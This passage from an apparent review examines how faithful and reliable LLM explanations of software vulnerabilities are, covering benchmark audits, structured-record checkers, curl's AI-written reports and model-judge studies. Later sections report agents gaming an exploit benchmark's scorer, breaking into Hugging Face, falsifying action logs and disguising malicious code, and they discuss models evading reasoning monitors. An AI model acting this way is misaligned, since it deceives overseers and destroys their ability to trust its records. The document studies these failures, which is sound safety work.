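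*To Err is Machine* (2024) describes a manual review of 300 responses from 14 earlier models. The reviewers found no errors in 44% of the responses. In 43%, the model had misread or failed to locate individual statements, and 10% contained invented details, repetition or similar faults. Only 9% had faulty inferences, although faulty logic was one of the two main problems in the 2026 audit. The difference may partly come from how errors were categorized, since a reviewer could classify an overlooked guard as either misreading or bad logic.

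*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses a model for the whole task of sorting errors. The model compares each wrong explanation with a reference, summarises what went wrong, groups a sample of the summaries into categories, and then assigns every error to one of them. This makes it practical to sort many thousands of errors, but the categories can include only what the model identified.

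### Rewriting code without changing its meaning

A correct explanation may depend on the code's meaning or on surface features such as names. To find out which, researchers rewrite the code so that it looks different but does the same thing, and ask the model again. When Ullah and colleagues changed the names of functions and variables or added library functions, GPT-4 gave incorrect answers in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 26%. Some of the changes were deliberately misleading, such as naming an unsafe function `non_vulnerable`.

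Lu and colleagues applied milder changes to 100 programs from Juliet, a public collection of small test programs with known flaws. They first removed comments such as "FLAW" and names that revealed the answer. They then used 26 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, while keeping the lines with the flaw unchanged. Every program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its meaning had not changed.

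The table gives the reasoning F1, in percent, for five of the ten models. This score works like ordinary F1, except that a flaw counts as found only if the model also states the right cause.

| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, rewritten | Flaw type named, original | Flaw type named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
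| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |

The ten models' scores fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points with the basic prompt and 14.5 points when the prompt named the type of flaw. Models sometimes change their answers between runs, but that wouldn't lower nearly every model's score. The most direct interpretation is that the models relied on surface features. They may also have memorized the original programs during training, since Juliet is public. Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether the original programs in the comparison still had comments such as "FLAW". If so, removing those comments caused part of the drop.

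Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the rewritten programs when the prompt named the type of flaw. Lu and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it to resist such rewrites. But its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, so it may simply have labeled more code as vulnerable.

Rewriting the code provides some evidence about faithfulness, unlike auditing a single explanation. If renaming a variable changes the stated cause, the name influenced what the model wrote, and an explanation based only on buffer sizes omits that influence. As with planted hints, the omission doesn't prove that the stated reasons played no part.

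### Checking a structured record

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) begins with a manual audit of 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. The flaw in each pair was a use after free, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. Two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for both versions of each function.

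| Model | Correct verdicts | Pairs with both versions flagged | Responses citing outside knowledge | Responses with claims the code can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

The results in the table don't support the abstract's general claim that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The closest number that Hu and colleagues report is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's claims from outside knowledge that were wrong. Since Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge in 44% of its responses, roughly 27% of its responses contained a wrong claim of this kind. Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives about 60% for Sonnet 5 if the two groups don't overlap, but the last two columns add up to between 21% and 28% for the other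 three models. These totals are also shares of all responses, not just of those with correct verdicts.

In one case, Sonnet 5 flagged both the vulnerable and patched versions of a Linux function, `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, and cited a known vulnerability by its catalogue number. Hu and colleagues object that this entry describes an error in reference counting (tracking how many parts of a program still need an object), not a use after free. The objection is doubtful because a reference-counting error can cause a use after free. The clearer mistake was applying the entry to the patched version too. The citation may even be the most faithful part of the explanation. If Sonnet 5 recognised the function and answered from memory, the catalogue number reveals this, whereas a careful analysis of pointers would have hidden it.

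For another function, `disk_seqf_stop`, Sonnet 5 answered "not vulnerable", saying that the Linux kernel always calls it with a valid argument by convention. The model hadn't received any code that established this convention, so the judgement was unfinished. But the explanation makes the assumption explicit, so a developer could check it.

Such claims are hard to find automatically in free prose, so Hu and colleagues built VERA, a tool that makes the model fill in a structured record and then checks it. They demonstrate VERA on a function that removes an entry from a cache. The function calls `cache_remove`, which, according to an outdated comment beside the call, removes the entry. In fact, `cache_remove` only deletes the entry's key from an index. A few lines later, the function frees the entry and its name, then writes the name to a log, which is a use after free. The model correctly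 answered that the function had a use after free, but it relied on the comment and located the flaw at the first access after `cache_remove`, when the memory was still valid. A second model, asked to judge the explanation, also relied on the comment.

The record has four parts. The first lists the pointers and the operations that allocate, free or access memory. The second tracks whether the memory is null, allocated or freed along each path through the function. The third gives a finding for each type of flaw, such as use after free, which is any access to freed memory. The fourth gives the verdict. VERA then applies eight checks.

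| Check | What it asks | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the record list the relevant variables and operations, without inventing any? | Program |
| Assumptions | Does every claim rest on the code shown? | Model |
| Paths | Has the record declared every path that it uses? | Program |
| Dead code | Does any step rely on code that can never run? | Program |
| Trace coverage | Does the trace include all the listed operations on the variables it follows? | Program |
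| State changes | Does each change of state match an operation in the code? | Program |
| Aliases | If two pointers refer to the same memory, do both change state together? | Model |
| Verdict | Do the findings and the verdict agree with the trace? | Program and model |

Three checks catch the error in the cache example. The scope check finds that the record omits the real frees and the access that causes the flaw. The assumption check finds no evidence that `cache_remove` frees anything, and the state check rejects the change to "freed" at that point. The path check confirms only that the record declares a path, so a model could pass it with an invented one.

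Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records from Sonnet 5. The path, state and verdict checks caught all the errors inserted to test them. For trace coverage, the text reports a detection rate of 91.5%, but the detailed results for the five types of flaw range from 59% to 71%, which cannot average 91.5%. The lower figures are safer to rely on, and they conflict with the claim that VERA matched or outperformed a model judge on every program-based check. A Mistral model that judged the same records caught at least 94% of the missing steps with almost no false alarms, but it raised many more false alarms on some of the other checks.

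VERA's assumption and alias checks are its weakest, and they are where unfinished judgements are most likely to appear. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the assumption check caught only 20% to 47% of the inserted errors and the alias check 17% to 33%. Other judge models gave very different results, and Hu and colleagues left both checks out of their main comparison. In the cache example, a program could catch the false assumption because it also led to a wrong change of state. But an assumption such as "every caller rejects zero" need not change the state of any memory, and in that case only the unreliable assumption check could find it.

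The main experiment tested six models on about 1,650 functions each. Errors were at least as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. The state check failed in 39% of records in both groups, and the verdict check failed in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of the others.

This may be less surprising if the verdicts were little better than chance, as in the manual audit. Some errors may also be clerical. In the record for `disk_seqf_stop`, a pointer became null and the next step used it, yet the model listed no null-pointer flaw. It may have reasoned badly, or it may have analysed the code well and filled in the form carelessly. Hu and colleagues don't report a human review of the flagged records, which could have helped distinguish reasoning errors from clerical ones.

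Hu and colleagues compared VERA with model judges that read free prose. They report that the judge found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where VERA flagged an error. But the judge had read a different document, a prose explanation of the same function by the same model, and an error in one need not occur in the other. The case-by-case comparison also implies a lower rate, at most 59% to 78% depending on the judge, so the 86.8% may count individual checks instead of whole records. Model judges can clearly miss errors in fluent prose, as three of them did with the false argument about zero characters in C strings. When Hu and colleagues prompted the judges to look for the eight kinds of error, the judges instead flagged too many, and one reported gaps in trace coverage in 97% of explanations.

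All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions. In 32% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable and patched versions contained exactly the same errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns, commit to "vulnerable" too early and then invent a trace to justify it. The records fit that account, but they would look the same if a model had misread both versions in the same way and based its verdicts on that misreading.

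The results for unreleased resources show that models can invent evidence when the evidence they need is missing. For example, a program that opens a file should later close it, but it may do so in a function that the model hasn't received. The models flagged 75% of the real leaks and 73% of the safe functions, so their verdicts hardly depended on whether there was a leak. Some records also listed release operations that didn't exist in the code.

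### Steps that cite their premises

In the errors that Lu and colleagues read, one mistake often led to another. A model misread a branch, for instance, and later used the misreading as a premise. They designed DAGVUL to make such dependencies visible. It trains a model to write its analysis as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. Some steps state facts taken directly from the code, others draw inferences, and the last ones conclude that a flaw is real or that the code is safe. Each inference has to cite the steps it depends on. If the model has already written steps $v_1$ to $v_{t-1}$, the next step must come from the set

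$$\{\,v : \mathrm{pa}(v) \subseteq \{v_1,\ldots,v_{t-1}\},\; v \notin \{v_1,\ldots,v_{t-1}\}\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(v)$ is the set of steps that $v$ depends on. In other words, the step must be new and all its premises must already be on the page. For `ResizeOutputTensors`, a graph might run as follows:

1. Fact: the function divides by `num_splits`.
2. Fact: nothing in the function rules out zero before the division.
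3. Fact: the calling code takes `num_splits` from the neural-network file without rejecting zero.
4. Inference from steps 1, 2 and 3: an attacker can make the function divide by zero.
5. Verdict from step 4: vulnerable.

A developer who doubts step 4 can check the three facts it cites. But the rule only requires the cited steps to exist. A model could omit step 3, infer step 4 from the first two facts and still follow the rule, so a well-formed graph can contain an unfinished judgement.

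In training, the model first learns from 8,157 example graphs. It then gets rewards for graphs in which every chain of steps leads to a conclusion, and for conclusions that match the known cause. A simple program can check the first condition, but the second depends on the judgment of another model, DeepSeek-R1.

Lu and colleagues tested DAGVUL on 114 samples held out from training. With the basic prompt, it raised the reasoning F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 71.0%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on prose reasoning. The reported precision and recall correspond to 33 of 57 flaws correctly explained, with 3 false alarms. The version trained on prose correctly explained 49 flaws but raised 46 false alarms. DAGVUL therefore scored higher by raising fewer false alarms, even though it explained fewer flaws.

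Without training, the graph format gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B scored 60.4% with graphs and 65.7% with an ordinary chain of thought. Even after training, every chain led to a conclusion in only 73% of Qwen3-8B's graphs and 68% of the graphs from a Llama model of the same size.

That Llama model scored 78.9% when the prompt named the type of flaw, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result of 76.1%. With the basic prompt, Claude scored higher than both small models. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that could open other files in the repository, scored 78.5% and 81.4% with the basic prompt and without DAGVUL's training. With 114 samples, differences of a few points are weak evidence, but the agents' results suggest that access to the missing code may help at least as much as a stricter format.

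### Revealed reasoning or a separate argument

Hu and colleagues describe the structured record as a way to make a model's implicit reasoning explicit, but neither they nor Lu and colleagues tested whether it does. A model could decide on "vulnerable" while reading the code and fill in the record afterwards, just as it could with a prose explanation. The record may even reflect the computation less accurately than prose would, because the model has to supply paths, states and step numbers that it may not have used.

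Lu and colleagues' method of making training examples adds to this doubt. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the known cause of each flaw and asked for a chain of reasoning that led to it. They discarded chains that copied the answer too closely, then had DeepSeek-R1 turn the rest into graphs. A model trained on these examples learns to imitate arguments written to reach a known conclusion, which could make its reports more accurate without making them more faithful.

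A developer checking a single report may only need the stated reasons to be accurate. If the three facts about `num_splits` are true and the inference follows from them, the function is vulnerable, even if the model answered because it recognised the function's name. A mathematical proof is likewise valid or invalid however the mathematician found it. As with CREED's conditions, the developer can check the facts and the inference against the code, which makes such an argument more useful than a faithful account of a guess, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

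"Safe" verdicts are harder to support this way, because one path from the file to the division proves that a crash is possible, but a proof of safety has to rule out every path. VERA can compare a record with the code the model received, and DAGVUL can require a graph to be complete in form, but neither can confirm that no dangerous path exists in code the model never opened.

A sound argument about one function is also weak evidence about the model's next verdict. A model that recognises well-known flaws and then writes correct proofs for them might do much worse on a company's private code. Anyone deciding whether a model may close alerts without human review needs to know what its verdicts depend on. Testing the model on rewritten code and vulnerable/patched pairs shows this better than auditing its finished reports.

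## Reports from systems in use

Lu and colleagues audited explanations of flaws that people had already verified. A new finding sent to a working software project has no reference answer, so a maintainer has to investigate whether it is true. Accounts from maintainers and AI companies show how well models' findings hold up when investigated this way. These accounts are harder to interpret than benchmark results because the cases are not a random sample and the people describing them usually have a stake in the outcome.

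### AI-written reports to curl

The fullest public account comes from curl, a thirty-year-old open-source tool for transferring data. According to LWN's *Stenberg*, a news item quoting curl's creator Daniel Stenberg, the project began paying bounties for vulnerability reports in April 2019. By May 2025 he had lost patience with AI-written reports. In a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, he said that anyone submitting a report would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be "AI slop", or worthless machine-written text. He added that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

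Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. At roughly two reports a week, that is about eleven slop reports and three real vulnerabilities. The 20% covers only reports the maintainers recognised as AI-written. Stenberg also complained of "human slop" and often suspected that an AI had written it but could not tell, so the true share of AI slop may have been higher.

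The project's countermeasures did little. LWN reports that asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but the reports kept coming. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours. ITPro reports that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, and the maintainers still had to work through them all.

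The project stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said the payments encouraged people to make up problems in bad faith. This limits what the false reports can show about AI models. A model may have invented a flaw unprompted, or a person who wanted the money may have pressed it for something that sounded critical. Whoever submitted the report may also have rewritten the model's reasons.

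Good AI-assisted reports were arriving at the same time. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* for 13 December 2025, Stenberg (2025) counted six reports in a week, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real vulnerability. Including that one, three vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, and people had found all three with AI-powered tools. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a Swedish news site's statement that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Many of these presumably concerned ordinary bugs, since a project can correct mistakes that don't affect security.

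Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop stopped being a problem in March 2026, although almost every report by then involved AI to some degree. By May, according to his *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving more than once a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. A passage from the same period in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) adds that the reports were typically long and detailed, and that Stenberg was working more than he ever had.

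It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Between January and March, the project ended its bounty and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and back. Developers also released new models. Any of these changes could have affected who sent reports and how carefully they worked. By spring 2026 almost all reporters used AI, so knowing whether a reporter had used it became nearly useless for sorting reports.

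Stenberg wants fewer worthless reports, and he admits that he envies projects whose disasters brought them money for full-time staff. He therefore has a reason to emphasise the workload, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the quality of AI-assisted reports, especially after complaining about them for a year.

The maintainers checked whether the reported flaws existed and did not need to know how a model reached its finding. The curl figures are therefore evidence about groundedness but not faithfulness.

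### Findings that attackers had to check

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* notes that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. According to details quoted in an AI Incident Database article, Claude claimed to have obtained login credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to validate every result carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

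If Claude found a real password in a file and reported access without trying it, the judgement was unfinished. If it made up the password, or tried it and reported success after it failed, the judgement was confabulated. A failed login looks the same in all these cases, so we would need a record of Claude's actions to tell them apart. When Claude reports information that turns out to be public, the information may be accurate, but Claude overstated its importance. It could have checked this by searching for the information elsewhere.

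Anthropic sells the model, and a dramatic account of its abilities can serve as advertising. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that AI companies may also benefit if defenders conclude that they need AI. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in the same database article, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. The passage about fabricated findings is more credible than the rest in one respect, because it makes the product look worse, though it also reassures readers about the danger. But "frequently" and "occasionally" aren't rates, so they can't be compared with the results of Lu and colleagues or Hu and colleagues.

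### What running the code can settle

A maintainer who has a working demonstration of a bug doesn't have to judge the AI model's argument for it. Suppose the AI model supplies a neural-network file that makes TensorFlow Lite crash with a division by zero in `ResizeOutputTensors`. The crash shows that `num_splits` can be zero. A developer can repeat the run on another machine without using the AI model or reading its explanation.

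The crash depends only on the file's contents, so it would be the same whether the model traced `num_splits` back through the callers, remembered the 2021 advisory, or altered files at random until one worked. A company could therefore confirm every flaw its model reported even if every accompanying explanation were unfaithful.

As with written arguments, a verdict of "safe" is harder to confirm, since another file might still cause a crash.

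Even a successful demonstration may not show that a fault is a vulnerability. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its Claude Mythos model through the Linux Foundation. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the results for curl, which listed five security issues. After several hours of work, the curl security team had confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability and classified another as "just a bug". The other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes to programmers who build curl into their own software.

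Someone could probably have written a program that demonstrated each of those three shortcomings. The verdicts would still have been wrong by the project's standards, because the documentation makes programmers responsible for avoiding the problem. This resembles the ten CREED findings that were right about a function but wrong about the program, except that here the missing evidence was a written rule. If Mythos never consulted the documentation, its judgements were unfinished, but if it read the documentation and still considered the behaviour dangerous, it disagreed with the maintainers about what counts as a vulnerability.

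Stenberg had expected a much longer list. His team had no reason to protect the model's reputation, so its review is a better check than a company's review of its own results. But five findings from a single mature project, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, are too small a sample to estimate Mythos's general accuracy.

Some tests accept a token in place of a demonstration. ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills, gives an agent a target program and a specified vulnerability to exploit. The agent must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which serves as proof that it broke in. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's runs of the benchmark worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, believe that a calculated flag would have passed, because OpenAI's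 scorer didn't check how the agent had obtained it.

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. For those targets, a correct flag would have seemed to confirm an impossible attack. A flag is therefore weaker evidence than a crash that maintainers reproduce themselves. It shows that the agent has the right data, but someone still has to establish that the agent could only have got it through the flaw.

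### Motives inferred from agents' traces

The same runs led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and raw reasoning trace.

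They concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding the benchmark's scorer, rather than stealing answers. Part of the evidence comes from the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Other AI agents read these traces and labelled each one with every reason they found.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
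| Solutions or other agents' transcripts in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another's transcript to learn about the scorer, and that they had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The figures of 97 and 89 are therefore better read as "nearly all" than as exact measurements, and the split between main motives is even less certain.

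The agents' behaviour is strong evidence that they held one of the beliefs stated in their traces. They wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, which was false. Although they already had a way to calculate their flags, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to make a flag look legitimate, and some risked failing their own tasks in experiments for the group. This would have been a strange use of their effort if they had thought that any correct flag would pass, and nothing in the real scoring system would have pushed them towards it.

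The behaviour is less useful for explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face. An agent looking for the scorer's code and one looking for answers would both break in and download private data. Telling those motives apart depends more on the traces, and a trace can leave out an influence, as the hint experiments showed. An agent might have joined mostly because others had, and then written down the reason that was circulating on the board. In one trace, the agent gave both kinds of reason, writing that the attack was out of scope but "task impossible, peers doing it".

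The agents don't appear to have written their traces to impress the scorer. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning and found no evidence, although at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. The agents often openly described their plans to cheat. Wijk and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on reasoning traces may have left the agents unconcerned about who might read them, but they aren't sure.

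This candour makes the motives that appear in the traces more believable, but it is less useful for ruling out motives that don't appear. The investigators found that agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans, yet one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a title and description that made it look like routine diagnostics. That was deceptive regardless of what the agent's trace contained. Wijk and colleagues therefore say that their searches can't exclude stronger cases of deception.

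### When the record of actions is unreliable

Agents can falsify the logs of their actions, even though these logs can seem safer to rely on than the agents' reasoning. With Project Ire, for instance, a reviewer could check a complete log to see whether the agent had ever opened a function's callers. But in at least 96 of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident (about 7%), agents had falsified some of the entries. They made the transcript show one command while a different one ran, or changed the recorded output.

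All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to set them up. But the first search for deception missed them all, and more careful tampering would have been harder to find. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity for technical reasons. A reviewer can therefore conclude that an agent never opened a file only if the log is complete and the agent could not have changed it. A company could meet the second condition by recording file access on a system the agent can't reach.

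Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a figure. Another confabulated a finding, reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The analysis agent that described the disguised code submission did not make clear that the submission was malicious. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but say they might have missed some.

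The researchers checked some parts of the investigation much better than others. They estimated when each action took place by using moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times and predicted them from the others, with a typical error of about 12 seconds. They also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. They could not test the motive labels this way because they had no set of agents whose real motives were known.

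Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published account to thirty verbatim excerpts from the traces, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the passages whose meaning they were unsure of. The marks show some of the uncertainty that an ordinary summary might leave out, but outside readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, could remove non-public information from the text, and suggested other edits. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, but they say they stand by their claims. Over three visits,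 OpenAI gave them progressively more data, including the transcripts that revealed the tampering.

### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

A week after that investigation appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Stack quotes the system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules overall.

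OpenAI has a commercial reason to present Astra as safe, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated this weakness. The monitors look for misbehaviour, such as sabotage. How well a monitor detects sabotage may not predict whether it would detect that a model had reported a function as vulnerable without opening its callers. The finding therefore can't be converted into a rate of unfinished or confabulated security verdicts, and it doesn't establish that Astra's explanations of vulnerabilities are less faithful than those of earlier models.

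If a model is less likely to write down incriminating information, an investigator can conclude less from not finding any in its reasoning trace. A repeat of the Hugging Face investigation with Astra's traces would have to rely more on what the agents did. OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the reasoning trace.

The same caution applies to one of the overview's favourable results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, which it may be, but if the flagging system relied partly on reasoning traces, some of the difference could have come from Astra's traces revealing less. Comparing the two models only on flags raised from their actions would help separate these explanations.

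## How people and model judges read explanations

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the Hugging Face transcripts, and the agents' summaries contained mistakes. Every explanation of a security verdict can be misread in the same way, because someone has to interpret it.

Someone has to explain what the part highlighted by attribution scores means. In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) computed scores for an intrusion detector that tracks what the programs on a computer do. In one alert, the highest score went to a web server starting a command shell. The score didn't show why this was suspicious, so they wrote a sample caption explaining that web servers rarely do this in normal data.

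A reasoning trace gives reasons in words, but someone still has to judge whether they are correct. If a trace about `ResizeOutputTensors` includes the claim that no caller rejects zero, a developer can either accept the claim or check the callers. A second model asked to assess the trace produces more claims that need checking, and so does a third model asked to assess the second.

A check that doesn't require trusting any model can stop this regress. A developer can read the callers, run a file that is supposed to cause the crash, or rename the function to see whether the verdict changes.

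A program can sometimes check whether a reasoning trace is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used school-level maths problems that allowed this. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces, although the models had learned from valid ones and had no incentive to hide anything. Other models, trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems, solved 82% of the problems that resembled their training data without ever writing a valid trace. The paper notes that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

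A company can also avoid an endless chain of explanations by using a reader whose error rate is known. If a model judge had caught 95% of the bad explanations in a realistic test, the company could rely on its judgments without asking it to explain them.

### Three model judges with the reference answer

Li and colleagues had three model judges and a person label security analyses by three open reasoning models. The judges were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, and each received the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. They decided whether the analysis matched the reference on three points: whether there was a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A majority vote settled each point, and a fixed rule turned the results into a label of "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". The person, a team member familiar with security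 analysis, labelled the same analyses without seeing the judges' labels.

For DeepSeek-14B, the jury chose the same label as the human reviewer in 42% of 59 cases. Labeling every analysis correct would have matched the reviewer in 53%. The jury also did worse than this rule on the other two models, with 56% against 65% for QwQ-32B and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek-70B. The table combines the results for all three.

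| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partially correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, all of them from DeepSeek-14B. It used that label 25 times, so the label was right 16% of the time. Picking analyses at random would have done slightly better, since 20% of them were incorrect. The jury's approval was more informative. Of the 68 analyses it called correct, the reviewer agreed on 58 and considered only 3 incorrect. A company that accepted only those 68 would have avoided most of the bad analyses but also rejected 44 good ones.

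Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two reviewers would reach by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often the jury and the reviewer used each label for DeepSeek-14B, they would have agreed by chance in 31% of cases, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.42 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.16$$

A second human expert, who had the same material as the jury, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.56. This agreement is only moderate, so the human labels aren't fully reliable, but it is far higher than the jury's agreement with either expert.

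The false argument about `strlen` and zero characters inside a string comes from this experiment. It was the only one of DeepSeek-14B's 16 incorrect analyses that the jury labelled fully correct. The jury far more often gave a bad analysis partial credit.

The labelling rule may explain part of this. An analysis counted as incorrect only if it was wrong about whether a vulnerability existed, regardless of whether its argument was valid. In the `strlen` case, the judges may have only compared the model's conclusions with the reference, while the human reviewers worked through the argument. The 18 good analyses that the jury called incorrect might be cases where the reference and the human reviewer disagreed about the code. If so, the results depend on the labelling rule and the reference answers as well as the judges' ability.

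Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that made the judges quote code for every condition the flaw required. The jury then labelled almost nothing correct. Hu and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave model judges a list of errors to look for.

A jury of models from three companies did better on the simpler question of whether an analysis was correct. It was right in 71% of cases for DeepSeek-14B and 81% for QwQ-32B, compared with 53% and 65% for always answering "correct". These results are exploratory, and Gemini, one of the judges, gave usable votes in fewer than a third of the DeepSeek-14B cases. The test set also deliberately included a high share of cases that the jury got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often a model judge would fail in ordinary use.

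Li and colleagues acknowledge that newer models will probably make better judges. But they add that agreement with human labels can't show that a judge is reliable when it may be better than the people who wrote the labels. Other evidence would then be needed, such as the result of running the reported exploit.

### Sources of monitor error

A monitor can fail because the trace doesn't contain the necessary information or because the monitor makes poor use of it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical account of both. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The gain $\delta$ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that has the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best one that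 has only the prompt. They prove that

$$0 \leq \delta \leq \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the amount of information that the trace adds about the property. If the trace adds nothing, even a perfect monitor gains nothing from it. Otherwise the bound is loose. For a yes-or-no property, the trace can add at most 0.69 units of information, and as little as 0.02 units already allows a gain of up to 20 percentage points.

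Real monitors aren't perfect, and the difference between their accuracy and that of the best possible monitor has its own limit:

$$\text{difference} \leq \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}$$

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from its trace. It would be large if the model reasoned in a private code. Elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges whether an output has the property. Suppose a trace cites the even-split check in `ResizeOutputTensors` as a guard against zero. If the monitor correctly predicts that the model will answer "safe" but doesn't notice that the check itself crashes, it has made an elicitation error.

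The jury in Li and colleagues' experiment received the final answers, so it didn't have to predict them. Its mistakes were therefore mostly elicitation errors, though some may have come from the labels or the rule. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to dominate with current models, and mention cases where misleading rationalisations distracted monitors. Using a model to monitor itself would remove the information gap but not elicitation error, because a model that mistakes the even-split check for a guard will probably make the same mistake when judging.

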